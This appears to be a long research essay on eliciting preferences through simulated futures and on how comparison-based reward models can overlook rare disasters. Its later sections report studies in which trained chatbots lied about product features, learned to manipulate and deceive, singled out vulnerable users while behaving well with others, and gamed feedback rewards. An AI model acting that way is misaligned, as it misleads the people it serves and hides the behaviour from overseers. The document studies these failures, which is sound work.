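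Other comparisons disagree about whether more vivid formats make people's answers more consistent. Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh (2016), in *Using virtual environments to improve the realism of choice experiments*, asked people about sea walls and restored dunes on New Zealand beaches. Those who saw video tours made fewer errors than those who saw still images, were less influenced by an option's position on the page, and were less likely to drop out. The two groups were also willing to pay different amounts. But Mokas and colleagues cite work by Shr and colleagues in which pictures made answers more random than text did.

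Virtual reality does not always change what people choose. *Beyond Surveys* (Koundouri, Daglis and colleagues, 2026) found that it affected people's preferences for measures against traffic in Athens. But Uldemolins et al. (2025) mention a 2017 study by Patterson and colleagues that found no significant difference between choices made from text and choices made in virtual reality.

A headset can also make judgments less stable. In *The utilization of immersive virtual environments* (2019), people went through an experiment on cycling environments twice. The judgments they gave inside the virtual scene agreed relatively poorly between the two rounds, while evaluations they gave afterwards were more stable. One possible reason for the poor agreement is that the unfamiliar equipment distracted them the first time. A developer could reduce this distraction by giving raters a practice session.

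### Riding in a car that drives like you

Unlike a street, a machine acts while people judge it, and they may not know how they want it to behave until they have used it. A company that makes self-driving cars might copy each customer's driving, assuming that careful drivers want careful cars and aggressive drivers want aggressive ones. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*

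Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a classroom projection screen. In a later session they rode as passengers over parts of the course, driven in four styles: cautious, aggressive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale wobbles so that they wouldn't recognise it.

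Basu and colleagues scored how cautious each style was from measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. On average, students preferred a more cautious style than their own. But on each of the four test stretches, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they thought was most like their own, and 46 to 67 percent failed to identify the one that actually was. One student said the car had left more room than they would have, though it was replaying their own driving.

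So a customer might sincerely ask for a car that "drives like me", then ride in one and find they dislike it. Basu and colleagues' experiment shows that a company can't safely infer what people want from a machine by watching how they do the same task themselves. It doesn't show a ride correcting a stated preference, because the researchers didn't ask students beforehand how they wanted to be driven.

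The evidence is thin. Fifteen students took part, and the simulator gave no feeling of motion, which may have affected their sense of speed. The preference for more caution was significant on only two of the four stretches, and on one of the other two, students on average preferred a less cautious style than their own. The analysis also seems to treat each student's choices on different stretches as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Students may also have picked the style they liked and then assumed it was theirs.

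A stronger design would ask people to choose, let them try their choice, and ask again. *Modelling the effect of travel experiences in modal choice using virtual reality* covers the first two steps. People chose among ways to travel, including air-taxis and a hyperloop, and then took the trip in virtual reality.

The AI dispatcher's phone manner is a similar case to driving style. A rater who says she wants a warm, chatty voice may find after two simulated emergencies that she wants a brisk one. She can learn this in ten minutes because what she is judging lasts only as long as a call. But she learns little from the calls about whether the town should have the system at all.

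### Experiments on technologies that do not exist

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) call for many more experiments of this kind. In what they call science fiction science, participants enter controlled versions of a possible future, and researchers vary its features and measure what people do as well as what they say. The motive is the Collingridge dilemma. Societies can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when they know least about its effects. By the time they find out, habits and institutions have formed around it.

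Rahwan and colleagues order the methods by how closely they imitate the future:

- **Text.** A survey asks people which risk of nanotechnology it is most important to avoid.
- **Pictures.** In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, visitors looked at drawings of unavoidable accidents and decided whom a self-driving car should spare. They made more than 40 million decisions.
- **Virtual or augmented reality.** People face similar accidents in a headset.
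- **A staged situation.** People take orders from a robot boss. Its blinking and neck movements are automatic, but hidden experimenters control what it says.
- **A staged environment.** Crews at the Mars Desert Research Station live in a purpose-built habitat to rehearse a mission.

The hidden experimenter lets researchers simulate a machine better than any they could build. For example, a developer could put an experienced human dispatcher behind the synthetic voice in the virtual kitchen. Text is sometimes the only option. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of drugs that would improve the mind, since nobody can simulate their effects.

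Some futurists also stage futures for audiences. In what Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan call "experiential scenarios", visitors walk into a setting from a possible future and meet its objects and people. These events can start a good discussion, but nobody can tell what the staging changed unless a second group reads the same scenario. Rahwan and colleagues note that people who work on experiential futures rarely talk to experimental psychologists, and say it remains to be seen how well any of these methods work.

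They name three reasons why such an experiment might fail to predict what happens. First, people today may not react as the technology's eventual users will. Even in familiar situations people are poor at predicting their feelings, and nobody in an experiment has had time to adapt. Second, the researchers may get the technology wrong. About 20 years ago, people answered survey questions about how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that improved their thinking, but the technology didn't develop that way. Third, society may change in the meantime, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

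Greater realism helps mainly with the first problem, because a good headset may help the rater react as if she lived in the town. If the dispatcher the town eventually buys works differently from the simulated one, or if its residents have grown up talking to machines, a more realistic scene only makes the wrong future more convincing.

Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study near-term technologies that have at least a small-scale prototype and whose effects would appear within the time an experiment takes. They also recommend technologies that would bring moderate change, closer to that of credit cards or in-vitro fertilisation than to that of electricity.

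It is hard to say how well the method predicts behaviour, even within these limits. Rahwan and colleagues' main example is their own research on self-driving cars, which began in 2016 with written scenarios. They credit it with informing policy recommendations and laws, but that influence does not show that it predicted what people would do. By 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, so researchers can now compare some of the early answers with how people behave.

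### Futures too large for an experiment

The AI dispatcher falls within the recommended range because Rahwan and colleagues name autonomous medical triage as a suitably narrow use of AI, and ranking emergency calls is a kind of triage. Researchers could study how callers react to such a system in its first week.

Many of the judgments developers might want about advanced AI are harder to collect. Suppose users ask an AI adviser whether a country should let AI systems run most of its economy. The technology has no small-scale prototype, the effects would take decades to appear, and work, family life and politics might all change at once. Rahwan and colleagues illustrate the problem with Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which free supersonic flying cars lead to the collapse of nation states. An experimenter could put someone in a simulated flying car for an afternoon, but the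 person would learn nothing about living without nations.

Experiments on how people cooperate with autonomous software seemed highly speculative until conversational systems such as ChatGPT made the question an everyday one. Particular technologies become easier to study as they get closer, but the effects of a changed economy would still take decades to unfold.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest studying AI's most sweeping effects through narrower applications, one at a time. This is sensible for researchers, who can choose what to study, but users will ask an AI adviser about the large questions. Judgments of the parts also may not add up to a judgment of the whole. A rater could try the AI dispatcher, an AI tutor and an AI benefits office, approve of each, and still object to a town where nobody ever has to deal with a human official.

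### What a scene leaves out and what a text leaves open

Suppose a developer tries anyway and builds an hour-long simulation of the town as it might be 40 years from now. The rater sees her kitchen, her neighbour and the paramedics. She doesn't see the dispatchers who lost their jobs, or the people in a village on the edge of the district who now wait longer for ambulances. She also can't see slow changes. The human staff might gradually lose the skill to take over, so that after 20 years a failure they could once have handled becomes a disaster, but nothing seems to happen on any one day.

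Institutions are even harder to show. The kitchen looks the same whether the town can cancel its contract with six months' notice or never, and whether or not anyone is liable for a death. Some important events also happen elsewhere, such as the same system failing in another town that night, or a school opening with the money the town has saved.

A scene also shows only one future. The rater may hate waiting for the ambulance without knowing that the wait would have been longer with human dispatchers. Bateman and colleagues avoided this problem by always showing an alternative coastline beside the present one. That is a fair comparison for a nature reserve next year, but a town 40 years from now won't have today's dispatchers, so the developer would have to invent the alternative too.

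Text can cover most of this in a few sentences, but readers fill in whatever it omits. Rahwan and colleagues warn that some participants will fill the gaps with science fiction they know. One rater may imagine a calm voice and another a sinister machine from a film, so they may disagree about the dispatcher because they are picturing different towns.

Readers who fill in the missing details of a description differently add mostly random noise to the training data, while a mistake in a simulated scene gives all the raters the same bias. Readers may also share a bias if they have all seen the same films and imagine the same machine.

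### How builders put their own views into a scene

Someone has to decide every detail of a scene, including those unrelated to the plan. Mokas and colleagues mention an experiment by Labao and colleagues in which people offered more money after seeing colour photographs than after seeing black-and-white ones. In another, by Hurtubia and colleagues, the warmth of the colours affected which urban design people chose. A developer who sets the kitchen scene on a sunny morning has influenced the rater, perhaps unintentionally.

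The builders of a simulation also decide which options people see. Basu and colleagues created the "cautious" driving style themselves, and on one stretch several students drove more cautiously than that. Those students could not choose a more cautious car because none was on offer. Bateman and colleagues fixed the route of the flight so that everyone would spend about the same time on each choice. This made the answers comparable, but it also let the researchers decide where the students looked.

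Participants may also guess what the builder hopes for and respond to that. Rahwan and colleagues list this as an open question about elaborate simulations, which may convey the experimenters' own vision of the future. The risk is greater if the company that sells the dispatcher also builds the kitchen.

Someone who thinks a written description is slanted can rewrite it in ten minutes, but replacing a slanted scene means building another one, which takes skill and time. Matthews and colleagues used free software and satellite images, and they still had to model and film every combination of features that changed the look of the beach. Interactive world models, which are AI systems that generate a scene and update it as the user moves through it, could make rival scenes much quicker and easier to build. But any details that nobody specified would then come from the model's training, and if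 a developer trained an AI adviser on people's reactions to those scenes, the adviser could pick up the model's assumptions about the future.

Developers could measure the builder's influence by giving two teams the same paragraph about the town. One team would favour the AI dispatcher and the other would oppose it, and each would build a scene that the other agrees is accurate. If raters who visit the two scenes reach different verdicts, the difference must come from details the paragraph left open.

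## What a reward model learns from described and from sampled futures

With either format, a developer has to turn the raters' reactions into numbers before training an AI adviser on them. This step can lose information about a rare disaster even if every rater judges correctly.

Suppose the town has two plans, with values invented for illustration. Plan A keeps the present dispatchers and is worth 0 every year. Plan B brings in the AI dispatcher and is worth +1 in 99 percent of years, when ambulances come a bit sooner, and −1,000 in the other 1 percent, when the system fails during a flood. Plan B averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 a year, so an adviser that goes by averages should recommend Plan A.

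### Scores from people who read the odds

Suppose raters read these odds and score each plan on an unbounded scale. Under the weighting formula from prospect theory, they treat the 1 percent chance of a flood as about 4 percent and the 99 percent chance of a good year as about 91 percent. If they don't also distort the values of the outcomes, they score Plan B at about −39. A reward model fitted to these scores ranks the plans correctly but scores Plan B as four times as bad as it is.

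The same exaggeration would reverse the ranking if the flood were milder. If the flood cost only 50, Plan B would be worth +0.49 a year on average and the town should adopt it, but the readers would score it at about −1.1 and reject it. Plan B is worth adopting if the flood costs less than 99, but readers who follow the formula reject it if the flood costs more than about 23.

### Comparisons of single rollouts

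Most developers collect comparisons instead of scores, and they usually convert them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one option depends on the difference between the two options' scores:

P(B preferred to A) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and e is about 2.718. B's chance of being chosen is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if B is 1 point ahead, and 95 percent if B is 3 points ahead. Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely.

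Suppose each rater watches one simulated year of each plan and chooses the one that went better. Plan B wins 99 percent of the comparisons. If Plan A's score is 0, the best-fitting score for Plan B is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The reward model therefore gives a higher score to the plan that loses the town 9 points a year on average than to the plan that loses nothing. Every rater was right about the two years she saw, and collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 4.6 more precise.

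Training the adviser on these scores makes the problem worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result of the standard training method. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the adviser originally recommended the two plans equally often, it will recommend Plan B 99 times as often as Plan A when β is 1, and 9,801 times as often when β is 2.

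Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's answer. If five raters each watch a different year of Plan B, the chance that most of them see a flood is about 1 in 100,000. Taking the majority would remove nearly all evidence of the flood from the data.

Raters can watch more years before they answer, but the ranking changes slowly. If each rater watches ten years of Plan B and adds up the outcomes correctly, she still prefers it 90 percent of the time, which gives it a score of about 2.2. Plan B loses most comparisons only when each rater watches at least 69 years.

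### Scores on a limited scale

The developer could instead ask raters to score each year they watch from −10 to +10. A rater who gives a good year +1 can score the flood no lower than −10, so Plan B averages at least 0.99 − 0.10, or +0.89, and still beats Plan A. Plan B would score worse only if the scale went below −99.

The rater could keep the flood at −10 and give a good year only +0.01. But if the form accepts only whole numbers, she has to round this to 0, and the data will no longer show that ambulances arrive sooner. The plans would then be in the right order, but only because the data left out Plan B's benefit.

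The method by Reddy and colleagues has the same limit. Users label behaviours as good, neutral or unsafe, and the developer gives each category a fixed reward, so a late ambulance and a flooded district count the same if the user labels both unsafe. Reddy and colleagues chose categories partly because they are easier for users, and say that a model with unrestricted numerical scores could also work.

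Scores without limits recover the true average of −9.01 if raters see enough rollouts. If they score 100 simulated years, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains a flood, in which case Plan B averages +1. There is also a 37 percent chance of exactly one flood, which gives −9.01, and a 26 percent chance of two or more, which gives −19 or worse.

| What the raters do | Score for Plan B, with Plan A at 0 | Plan that scores higher |
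|---|---|---|
| Read the odds and score without limits | about −39 | A |
| Watch one year of each plan and compare | about +4.6 | B |
| Watch single years and score them from −10 to +10 | +0.89 | B |
| Watch a very large number of years and score without limits | −9.01 | A |

In this table, only the readers make a psychological error. The raters who compare single years or use the limited scale judge accurately, but the reward model still prefers the wrong plan. If people who watch a few rollouts also neglect the rare outcome, as they often do in experiments, their neglect adds to the error.

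### From video clips to generated behaviour

Developers adopted comparisons for good reasons. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train AI agents on tasks for which nobody could easily write down a reward, such as getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then saw pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds, or called the two equally good. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of this work, and new behaviours like the backflip took about an hour. In some tasks people found comparisons easier to give than scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

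This reward model scored each moment in a clip instead of a whole plan, and the agent learned to maximise the total. This helps when disasters are rare, because a flood in 1 percent of runs lowers the agent's average if its score is low enough. But even accurate comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order. Raters will always prefer a good year to an unchanged one and an unchanged one to a flood. If the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison and uses the usual penalty on large scores, the three outcomes end up evenly spaced, for example at +1, 0 and −1. Plan B then averages +0.98 and again ranks first.

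Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, to allow for mistakes. This is sensible for a backflip but would do harm with the two plans. Random answers alone would favour Plan A in 5 percent of all comparisons, so the choices of the few raters who preferred it because they saw a flood would look like mistakes. The fitting procedure would then raise Plan B's score until something else, such as the penalty on large scores, stopped it.

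Because the program that Reddy and colleagues built searches for behaviours with very low scores, its user can find the flood without simulating a hundred years. But the share of floods in such data doesn't reflect how common floods are, so the developer has to get the odds from another source.

Since then, developers have mostly applied the method to language models, with raters comparing written answers. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) note in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that human comparisons have worked well for teaching models to follow instructions and behave safely, but the greatest advances in reasoning came from tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a town should hand over its emergency calls, so developers still need human judgments to train an adviser for such questions.

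### Hidden context and the Borda count

The two-plan example is a case of a more general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity. If the reward model receives only a description of Plan B, whether the rater happened to see a flood is also hidden context.

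In their own example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the low-income students who needed the information are much worse off. Like the flood, their loss is large but appears in a small share of the comparisons.

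Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats the others in a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every option any score. With only two plans, Plan B's Borda count is its 99 percent chance of beating Plan A.

A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because the data doesn't contain the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it has. If the flood in Plan B cost 2 points instead of 1,000, the plan would be worth +0.97 a year on average and the town should adopt it, but it would still win exactly 99 percent of its comparisons with Plan A.

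Comparisons give the right ranking when the hidden variation is the same for every option and has an ordinary shape such as a bell curve. If both plans had equally bad disasters equally often, the one that was better in most rollouts would also be better on average. The ranking can be wrong when one plan has a rare disaster and the other doesn't, and that difference is probably why a developer would want a judgment about the plan.

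Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that averages are always better than the Borda count, which gives less weight to extreme values. That can be good when a few people hold extreme preferences, since catering to them could be dangerous. The argument is much weaker when outcomes differ by chance rather than because people disagree, since the residents who enjoy the 99 good years are the same people who would live through the flood.

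### Later work on the same problem

Zhao and colleagues showed that comparisons can fail even when the raters agree perfectly and never make mistakes. In their proof, this happens because a model can't work out the ideal approach for each question and has to use the same approach for many. An approach that is seldom the best for any one question will lose most comparisons, like Plan A, but it can still be the best overall. For example, a model that double-checks its work can avoid occasional serious errors.

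They tested this with 50 maths and reasoning questions. For each question, they gave an AI rater, Gemini 2.0 Pro, two correct answers, one direct and one that reconsidered earlier steps. It preferred the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. A rater who saw only answers that happened to be correct would have little reason to value the checking.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much value the Borda count can lose when raters' values all lie between 0 and 1 and raters make more mistakes when options are close. If they would pick the worst possible answer over the best only about once in 22,000 comparisons, the best option can be at most about 25 times as good, on average, as the one with the highest Borda count. This is reassuring in general but doesn't help much with floods. On a scale where the flood is 0 and a good year is 1, Plan A is worth 0.999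 and Plan B 0.99, so an adviser that chose Plan B would seem to lose less than 1 percent.

A different voting rule would not help either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the Borda result again and proposes a rule that can choose randomly among several answers, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the mixture on average. This is useful when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule always chooses an option that beats every other, so it would choose Plan B.

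The Borda count also depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the developer adds 99 nearly identical versions of a Plan C, under which the town loses 1 point every year, and collects equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. Plan A beats each version every time, and Plan B beats each one 99 percent of the time. This difference is just enough to put Plan A ahead of Plan B, although neither plan has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical risk, because language models often generate many versions of the same answer. They describe a method that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but it works only if the developer can measure how similar two answers are.

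Halpern and colleagues also discuss reward models that can't give every option its own score and have to generalise from shared features. Such a model may score the answer every rater preferred below the alternative, because training maximises overall fit, which can mean getting one unanimous comparison wrong to fit many others. Training could override a few comparisons involving floods in this way to fit thousands about ordinary years.

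### Can raters' mistakes reveal how bad the flood is?

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, but if raters sometimes make mistakes, comparisons can in theory also show how much better one option is than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this for raters who err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, choosing the worse option more often when the two are close in value.

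This doesn't help with a catastrophe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers an option that is 20 points worse only about once in 500 million comparisons. Raters would therefore prefer an unchanged year to a flood practically every time, whether the flood is 20 points worse or 1,000, and no realistic dataset could distinguish the two. Mistakes are also unlikely to correct the ranking of the two plans. If raters always recognise the flood as worse, Plan B loses most comparisons only if they prefer a good year to an unchanged one less than 50.5 percent of the time, which would mean they barely noticed that the ambulances came sooner.

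Zhao and colleagues add that nobody can check whether real mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, and that training could still go badly wrong if they follow a slightly different one. They suggest collecting a few numerical scores along with the comparisons, such as a flag on especially bad outcomes. In theory this removes much of the loss, but a limited scale could undo the benefit for the reasons above.

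A developer could also ask raters to compare the odds directly, for instance by asking whether they would accept a 1 percent chance of a flood in return for faster ambulances. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) concludes that when chance affects what happens, a developer needs comparisons of this kind to learn how much outcomes are worth. But raters are then reading probabilities again and overweighting the small ones.

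*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) argues that such comparisons are unnecessary if raters can compare long stretches of time, because how often an event happens over time can stand in for its probability. Instead of reading "1 percent", a rater could compare a century of Plan A with a century of Plan B that includes one flood. Plan B would be worth −901 in total, so she should reject it. The argument seems sound for events that a town can recover from. It is harder to apply to an event that can happen only once, such as the town's destruction, because there would be no later years to include.

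Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. They tried this on data in which half the raters had chosen the more helpful answer and the other half the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They tested it on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. With the low end of its range as the score, one version of the new model did so 13 percent of the time and judged helpfulness almost as well as the ordinary one.

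For the two plans, the method would show that opinions of Plan B vary, but not how bad its bad cases are. Suppose the model gives Plan A a single fixed score and represents Plan B's scores as a bell curve. Since Plan B loses 1 percent of comparisons, the lowest 1 percent of its curve must lie below Plan A's score. A cautious developer might judge Plan B by the score that marks off this lowest 1 percent, the cut-off Siththaranjan and colleagues used, and would find it exactly equal to Plan A's score. The curve would be the same whether the flood meant a loss of 2 points or 1,000.

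### AI models that read odds or outcome histories

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters because they are cheap and fast. A model could read a thousand simulated years and tally the outcomes, which no person would want to do. Whether it can stand in for human raters depends partly on whether it treats described and sampled odds as people do.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* with 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Both groups chose between two gambles at a time. Sometimes they read the odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100 and a 30 percent chance of nothing, and sometimes a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The researchers call the difference in choices the "description-history gap". A list is close to how a developer would probably show rollouts to a model, though it is not quite experience, because nobody draws the outcomes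 one at a time.

The models fell into two groups. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, whether they were given the odds or a list of payoffs. The choices of conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, depended more on the order of the options and on whether the amounts were gains or losses, and they changed a lot when a list of payoffs replaced the odds. The description-experience gap was modest for the leading reasoning models but large for most of the smaller, openly available ones.

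No model's choices closely matched people's. Among the leading models, the highest correlation between a model's choices and human choices was 0.42. The lists also moved people's choices closer to maximising the average payoff, but moved the models' choices further from it.

The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the researchers seem to have picked ones where people's choices are known to depart from the average payoff. This probably makes people and reasoning models look more different than they would on ordinary choices. Many models also did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, so the size of the gap depends on how many payoffs the models see.

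Other evidence comes from models that learn as they go. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 110 people choose 100 times between two options. After each choice, they saw what both options had paid. One task, which resembles the town's two plans, offered either 0 for sure or a risky option that paid +1 in 90 percent of rounds and −10 in the rest, which is slightly worse on average. People chose the risky option 71 percent of the time, and the models chose it between 74 and 90 percent of the time.

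The models' averages were similar to people's, if a little more extreme, but the two groups reached them in different ways. Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but one round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices. People were least affected by the loss three rounds after it happened, and then gradually became more wary again for about ten rounds. GPT-4o mini's choices matched a simple rule of picking whichever option had just paid more up to 98 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people.

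A rater that follows the latest outcome would be nearly useless for judging the town. Even after 300 rollouts, it would choose by the last one, which 99 percent of the time would be a year without a flood. The developer would get the same mistaken preference for Plan B as from raters who watched only one year. Newer reasoning models may not have this weakness. They handled histories much better in Ge and colleagues' study, but they didn't learn from feedback there, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

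### AI models that see images

Developers who want to use simulated scenes would need raters that can process images. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six such models the same moral dilemmas in three forms: a short text, a picture in the style of a sandbox video game with the dilemma written on it, and a detailed caption that the models had written about the picture. The caption allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the extra detail from the effect of the image.

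In some dilemmas, the researchers varied how many people an action would save and how many it would kill, from one saved and ten killed to ten saved and one killed. With text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio improved. Llama-3.2-90B, for example, acted about 10 percent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 percent at the best. With images, it acted between 30 and 35 percent of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B went from acting about 10 percent of the time with text to nearly always with images, even when acting would kill far more people than it saved. Models mostly made the same choices with captions as with text, so the images themselves seem to have caused the difference.

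The models could read nearly all the text in the images, so they weren't just missing the numbers. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers do most safety training on text and that it doesn't carry over to images. They also propose that images trigger something in the models like people's fast, intuitive thinking, though that is only an analogy. The game-like pictures may also have made the models treat the dilemmas as games, as researchers have suspected people in headsets do. Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent than the others, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller.

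LLaVA's shift looks like the footbridge result, but people in the headset seemed to think more about the consequences, while the models' choices depended less on how many would die. A developer who checked only how often a model chose to act could mistake this for human-like behaviour.

### Whether such raters can stand in for people

Once someone has decided that a flood is 1,000 times as bad as faster ambulances are good, working out that Plan B is worth −9.01 a year is arithmetic, and reasoning models seem to do this better than people. But how bad a flood is compared with a slightly longer wait depends on what the residents value. A model can at best predict their answer, and that prediction needs checking against real people.

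AI raters also make errors harder to notice. People who sample rollouts see different ones and disagree, so the developer can tell that something varies. A single model that labels every comparison may make the same mistake throughout, and running it again doesn't provide an independent opinion. Using several models helps only if they differ, and in Ge and colleagues' study the leading models within each group made very similar choices.

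Horowitz and Plonsky's results suggest that how often a model agrees with people's labelled comparisons is a weak test of the model, because two raters can choose the risky plan equally often for unrelated reasons. A developer would learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as the flood's cost, probability or year, and checking whether the model's judgments change as people's do.

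## Rating an AI's advice after seeing simulated consequences

The raters in the two-plan example judged the plans themselves. Judging an AI adviser's recommendation of one of the plans adds a problem. A rater who scores the advice as soon as she has read it doesn't know how it will turn out, so she is scoring her own forecast, which the adviser has just influenced.

Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot that learned to make up television features. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they score the AI's advice. Their paper, first posted in 2025 and published in 2026, is probably the most direct test so far of using simulated consequences to train AI.

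### A forecast the adviser can change

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 30 percent chance that the cheapest one in the shop has it. A purchase that meets her need is worth +1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and leaving without buying is worth 0. Buying the television is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so she should leave. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she does. If it assures her that the television has 8K, she may become 95 percent confident that it does. She then expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from the purchase and gives the chatbot a high rating, even though the chance that the television has 8K is still 30 percent.

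Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing what follows a conversation. In simplified notation, U is the total worth to the user of everything that happens afterwards, with later events counting a little less than earlier ones, and E is an average:

V_foresight = E[U | what the person believes after the conversation]

V_hindsight = E[U | what a simulator predicts]

The false assurance raises the foresight value of buying from −0.4 to 0.9, but the hindsight value of buying stays at −0.4. The chatbot's words still affect its hindsight rating because they affect what the customer does. The honest chatbot scores higher because the customer leaves without buying, which is worth 0, whereas the lie leads her to buy, which is worth −0.4 on average.

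Training on immediate approval can produce manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who read a few typical conversations would probably have missed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on real users' simple positive or negative reactions raised positive feedback in live tests, but also gave the model ways to game the reward.

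### How hindsight simulation works

A user asks for advice, the assistant gives it, and the user makes a choice, such as buying one of three televisions or none. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, then simulates the result. After seeing two such conversations and their results, the rater picks the better one. The developer uses these comparisons for training in the usual way, so the only change is what the rater knows when she judges.

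Raters with partial hindsight learn only how the user's own choice turned out, for example whether the television she bought has 8K resolution. Raters with oracle hindsight get full information, including about the options she turned down. A resident of the town has partial hindsight, because only a simulation could show her how the same year would have gone with human dispatchers.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, they generated sets of three options, each with a price and eight features, such as whether an Italian restaurant makes fresh pasta. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw all of this, but the customer had to ask for it. Each customer insisted on a particular feature, and some also wanted the lowest price.

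Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 further cases for testing. Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge, so no people took part at this stage. The chatbots being trained were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The researchers measured how well customers actually did with a score they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

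### Satisfaction and true utility during training

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task with partial hindsight. Satisfaction and true utility both range from −1 to 1. PPO is the standard training method and uses a separate reward model, while DPO (direct preference optimization) does not use one.

| Training method | When the judge rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
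| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate ratings got nearly perfect satisfaction scores, but their customers would have been better off buying nothing. When chatbots were trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and true utility both rose during training. The two measures also moved together when training used oracle hindsight. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast between immediate and hindsight ratings in the restaurant and course settings.

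A true utility of 0.18 is not much better than leaving the shop every time, although the highest possible average is below 1 because sometimes no option has the required feature. Satisfaction also ended lower, at about 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.9 with immediate ratings. Honest chatbots sometimes have to disappoint customers, so a company that compared these chatbots by satisfaction would have chosen one of the dishonest ones.

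PPO did more damage than DPO when the judge rated immediately. This may be because a chatbot trained with PPO keeps producing new answers and having them scored, which gives it more chances to find answers that please without being true.

Liang and colleagues then gave the chatbots trained only on shopping some unrelated tests. One asked Llama-3-8B to say whether answers to questions contained made-up information. The original model was right 57 percent of the time, the model trained on immediate ratings 50 percent, which is about what guessing would give, and the hindsight model 58 percent. Most of the gap between the two trained models comes from the harm done by immediate ratings, since hindsight training barely improved on the original model. On four other tests for made-up information, the average scores were 44, 43 and 50 percent, in the same order. The hindsight model also refused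 to reveal people's email addresses 71 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the original. It isn't obvious why shopping advice would teach a model that, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores.

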